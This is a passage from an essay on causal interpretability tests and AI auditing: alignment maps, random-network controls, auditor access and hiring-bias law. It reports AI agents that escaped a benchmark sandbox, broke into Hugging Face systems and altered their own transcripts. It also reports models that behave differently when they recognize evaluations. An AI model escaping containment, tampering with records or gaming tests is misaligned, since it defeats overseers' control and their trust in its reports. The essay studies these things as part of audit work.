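Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards for a good explanation guarantee a unique one. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, they searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, whether they started from circuits or from candidate algorithms. Many circuits remained even after they selected for faithfulness and small size. The standards therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation. The method requires networks small enough to search completely, so the result doesn't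 show how many explanations a model like Claude would have.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps between the network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They prove that any algorithm that solves a task can match any network, provided that:

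- someone could in principle list all the possible inputs, as with finite texts;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

A complex enough map can read the whole input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would answer, and write back an activation that produces that answer. A perfect match then reflects the power of the map and is weak evidence about the network.

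The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In practice, the researchers learned some of these maps fairly easily. On a version of the "Mary and John" task, non-linear maps matched a simple algorithm to randomly initialized Pythia models with 100% accuracy on sentences held out from training. Those models can't do the task, so the match appeared even where the last assumption fails. With linear maps, the match in the largest model tested was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

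These tests therefore depend heavily on the limit to linear maps, which is justified mostly by empirical evidence. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But in the 2025 competition on locating variables, methods that allowed curved representations did better than purely linear ones. A tester who uses these non-linear methods needs a separate check that the result comes from the model and not from the map.

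### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that AI research has a similar problem, since many methods, including causal ones, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, for example, sparse autoencoders often got similar quality scores on trained and random models.

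The proposed test runs the same analysis on the real network and on many randomized copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (number of copies + 1)

Suppose swapping a learned direction gives the predicted answer 75% of the time. If 3 of 20 random copies do as well, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19, and the result is unconvincing. If none does, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

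The paper's experiments apply this test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of movie reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomized copies. A third experiment predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, but the final layers of the trained model predicted it clearly better than randomized layers, so training had improved the predictions.

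None of these experiments involved an intervention, so the case against causal tests rests on other work, mainly the toy networks of Méloux and colleagues and the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues. Plain activation patching is less open to this criticism because it has no trained parts, and Vig and colleagues found almost no effect in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A random network is also an awkward control for a hiring test, because its outputs may not differ between names, which would leave no gap for a patch to close. Randomizing a single block of the model, or shuffling the labels used to find a direction, may be more informative.

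More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which behaviour it covers, which interventions it should predict, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They would also report the uncertainty and any rival explanations that fit equally well. A redundant network would still have more than one circuit. More data would narrow the margin of error, but A and B in the earlier example would remain tied until someone tried a different intervention.

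### False alarms and missed faults

Standard controls, such as random changes of the same size and fresh test inputs, are good at catching chance findings and general damage. They are much worse at catching a learned direction that activates a dormant pathway, because such a direction can have a larger effect than random ones and still work on new inputs. They also do little to reveal redundancy, since disabling a component that has a backup can have as little effect as disabling a random one.

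| Failure | Likely error | Do the standard controls catch it? | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural activations | False alarm | General damage, yes; a specific hidden route, often not | Limit later neurons to their usual ranges |
| Self-repair | Missed fault | No | Measure the direct contribution; ablate backups together |
| A learned direction with a dormant route or inflated effect | False alarm | Mostly not | Patch the whole activation at the same place |
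| Sensitivity to score or replacement value | Either | No | Repeat with a second score and a second replacement |
| Sensitivity to prompts | Either | Yes, if the fresh inputs use new wording and formats | Test each format separately |
| Repairing only where tracing points | A failed or inferior repair | Fresh inputs reveal a failed repair, but not a better alternative | Compare repairs in several places |
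| Several sufficient circuits | Missed fault | No | Intervene on the candidates separately and together |
| An overly flexible map | False alarm | Not reliably, even with fresh inputs | Run the same search on randomized networks |

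## Use in real audits: access, laboratories and law

Who can run these tests on a deployed system depends mainly on who holds the model's weights. An employer that screens applicants with a closed model like Claude can't give an auditor access to the model's internals, but an employer that runs a downloadable model can.

| Who is testing | What they can usually reach | Tests they can run |
|---|---|---|
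| An outsider with an account | Prompts and answers, sometimes word probabilities | Paired-input tests; edits to written reasoning, if the service allows them |
| An employer using a closed model | The same, plus its own prompts and past decisions | Also comparisons of selection rates |
| Anyone, if the weights are downloadable | The whole model, but not necessarily the employer's prompts | All the input and internal tests |
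| The developer of a closed model | The model, its training data and earlier versions | All of these, plus retraining |

The employer's prompts matter even when the model is public. Karvonen and Marks found that a gap may appear only when the prompt describes the company, so an auditor who tests the same model with a different prompt may miss it.

### What access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for letting auditors see more than prompts and answers. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures such as backdoors. A developer that knows the test prompts can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who see only the final output can't tell the model's contribution from that of the filters around it.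 A model's explanations of its decisions often don't match how it made them. When a black-box audit finds a fault, it gives the developer little beyond examples to train on.

Auditors with access to a model's weights could use gradients to find attacks more efficiently. They could also fine-tune the model to see whether it still has harmful abilities that its safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

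Later research supports the premise about explanations but gives less support to the claim that internal access allows stronger assurances that a fault is absent. In the example given for that claim, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. The reasoning is sound, but a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode a political view that the user has just stated. The auditor then has to show that the model doesn't use this information, which is much harder when the information may also affect the output through a second route. Moreover, the most successful tools in AuditBench were black-box ones.

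In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that any audit needs at least black-box access, which lets the auditor send the model prompts and see its answers. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so a flaw in the data, the training procedure or the architecture doesn't prove a flaw in the model. Only tests of the finished model provide evidence that an auditor can attribute to it. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to that model. It reveals the least about trade secrets, and one standard test can work on many different systems.

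To decide whether an auditor needs more, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function g of the model f, and the model complies if g(f) is zero or less. For a limit η on the gap between two groups' selection rates, this is

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

The auditor also has to choose whether to presume that the model complies or that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 5 percentage points and the estimated gap is 4, with an interval from 1 to 7. The interval includes gaps both below and above the limit, so the model passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails on the same data if the auditor presumes non-compliance. Presuming compliance also gives the company a reason to hand over as little data as possible, while presuming non-compliance gives it a reason to hand over plenty.

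The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, and they cite Casper and colleagues on the value of internal access for correcting a fault. The papers differ mainly over whether an auditor should have to justify each further level of access. For decision pathways, I think the hypothesis being tested usually determines how much access the auditor needs.

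Auditors need only prompts to test whether changing an applicant's name moves the interview rate by less than one point, but they have to change the model's race signal to test whether the effect passes through it.

Current models can recognize many tests and may behave differently during them, so Cen and Alur go too far when they also write that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

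### Intervening without receiving the weights

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to give auditors internal access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The first is an interface that runs the auditor's experiments on the model and returns the results. In one version, auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The second is a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar on-site work, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would cover what the AI auditors learn.

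Activation patching should suit a remote interface fairly well. The auditor chooses two résumés and a layer, the developer's software copies the activation from one résumé's run into the other's, and the auditor needs to see only the decision scores, not the activations. The interface would still need limits, because Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities, such as the products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

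Being on site doesn't guarantee this kind of access. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful changes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

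Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody read its internals. That may be right, but access alone might not have been enough. When Wen and colleagues patched activations in agents that act over several steps, the patches did no better than chance at any layer. Without access to activations, outside investigators who can rerun a closed model could at least change one part of a transcript and see whether the agent still attacks.

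### What laboratories test before release

Developers have access that outsiders lack, and Anthropic has used it to test why a model behaved well. Researchers were concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might behave better when it recognized an evaluation. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report released with the model in 2025, describes experiments that weaken the model's internal signals of being tested. The experiments covered "honeypots" (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and longer automated audits.

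According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers found sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, which had become more active during the later stages of training. They also derived directions from pairs of statements that presented a scenario as either fictional or real. Steering against these features and directions made the model mention less often that it was being tested, and sometimes made it misbehave more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong commentary, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

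Only internal signals changed while the scenarios stayed the same, so the increase suggests that the model's perfect score depended partly on recognizing the test. But the 8% figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because honeypots are unusually tempting and steering can have side effects. To attribute the whole increase to test recognition, one would have to subtract the effect of equally large changes in unrelated directions. The experiment also can't show that the model was faking safety to get past the audit, as the commentary claims, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction might act cautiously without trying to pass.

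Anthropic ran the same kind of test on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that system card, reports that weakening the signals made the model cooperate more with human misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the signals weakened, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. That comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model than the increase in cooperation alone.

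Anthropic's checks also include a simple paired-input test, in which a Claude model rates a transcript with and without being told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b* of the same unofficial summary reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts attributed to Claude, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Reports on later models don't always include an intervention. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts, and a judge model score them. The judge model classified 43% of the transcripts as cases where Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card contains almost nothing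 about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because the claim that awareness shaped a choice is causal, and neither a readout of the activations nor a probe can establish it.

Anthropic now has tools that make such readouts much easier to understand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description has preserved much of the information. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions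 for being true, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. That work includes investigating why a model misbehaved and monitoring models through their activations. One reason for the urgency is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text for black-box monitors to check.

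In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. This change may help auditors who want to know whether one signal affects one decision, because they don't need a complete map of the model to find out.

### A government tool that infers causes from data

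The US Department of Defense funds AI Robustness (AIR), a free tool from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. AIR infers real-world cause and effect from data, then checks whether a classifier's predictions agree with it, without examining the classifier's internals.

Testa (2024), in *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health*, demonstrates it on drones that photograph targets. The drones can start from either of two bases, and a classifier predicts whether a mission will succeed. Users suspect that the classifier underestimates how much the choice of base matters. They give AIR the training data, the classifier, and a file that ranks the variables by what can affect what. Temperature can affect the build-up of ice, for example, but not the reverse. AIR then works in three steps:

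1. It searches the data for a causal diagram that is consistent with the file.
2. It finds two sets of variables that an analyst could adjust for to remove misleading correlations. In the example, one set contains the sensitivity of the region and the other the urgency of the mission.
3. It uses each set to estimate how much changing the base would change the chance of success, with a confidence interval.

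Finally, the user compares the classifier's own predicted effect with both intervals. In an invented example, the data imply that moving to the farther base lowers the chance of success by 12 to 28 percentage points under one adjustment and by 10 to 25 under the other. A predicted drop of 2 points would fall outside both intervals. In Testa's demonstration, the classifier's prediction fell outside both intervals, so he advises planners to be wary of its predictions and to look at region and urgency when retraining it.

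"Bias" here means a wrong estimate of an effect, whether or not it involves discrimination. AIR can detect when a model responds consistently to a feature but gives it the wrong weight, a fault that name-swapping would miss. Its answer depends on the causal diagram, though. If the data leave out a common cause of the choice of base and the mission's success, both intervals may be wrong and a sound classifier may look faulty. AIR also can't show which part of a neural network produced the error. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* presents AIR as a way for agencies to meet federal guidance on continuous testing. The institute is still looking for defence partners to try it, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works in the field.

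### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and effective from 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

According to Cen and Alur, the audit must report selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also report impact ratios, which divide each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. These figures all measure outcomes, and the law doesn't require an auditor to find out how the tool reached its decisions.

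It doesn't require a paired-input test either. Audits must use historical data from real applicants, and may use test data, such as invented résumés, only when there is too little history for a statistically significant result. An auditor may choose to add a name-swapping experiment. Without one, the auditor can't tell whether a gap between groups comes from the tool or from differences between the applicants. The analysis by race also excludes applicants who didn't state their race, because the auditor may not guess it or use the tool's guess.

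Cen and Alur also point out a flaw in requiring statistical significance. A test can show significant evidence of a gap, but not that the gap is exactly zero, so an auditor who keeps collecting data until the result is significant would never finish auditing an unbiased tool. Setting a tolerance in advance, as in their formula, would avoid this.

The EU AI Act classes most AI systems for recruitment as high-risk. Providers must assess whether these systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market, and they generally do this themselves. The requirements cover data quality, documentation, accuracy, robustness and human oversight as well as bias. Providers must also monitor the systems afterwards and reassess them after a substantial change. A provider could use activation patching as evidence that it had dealt with a known bias, but the Act doesn't prescribe any test of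 internal pathways.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the 2026 date may no longer be in force.

### What a rejected applicant could obtain

In New York, a rejected applicant like Todd Baker could read the public summary of the audit. He would learn how often the tool selected men and women or members of different racial groups, but nothing about his own application. Cen and Alur acknowledge that statistical audits don't show whether a system made a mistake in a specific case.

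Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the EU may have a right to an explanation, which may entitle them to a remedy. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems, including hiring systems, a right to an explanation from the organization that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That wording doesn't clearly entitle anyone to a causal test.

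An employer might therefore send Baker the model's written reasons, including its criticism of his career in government IT. These reasons would look complete, even though the model had called the same career transferable when the applicant was Tamika Williams. Casper and colleagues cite a stricter standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced its output. The written reasons alone aren't enough to establish that they meet this standard.

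The employer could give a more informative answer by rerunning Baker's résumé under several other names, with enough repeats to average out the model's randomness. This would show whether the name made a difference in his case, and it wouldn't require access to the model's internals. But the employer would need the original prompt, the settings and the same version of the model. Vendors change and withdraw models, as Facchini found when repeating an audit, so an employer that depends on a vendor's model may have to run these tests at the time of the decision and keep the results.
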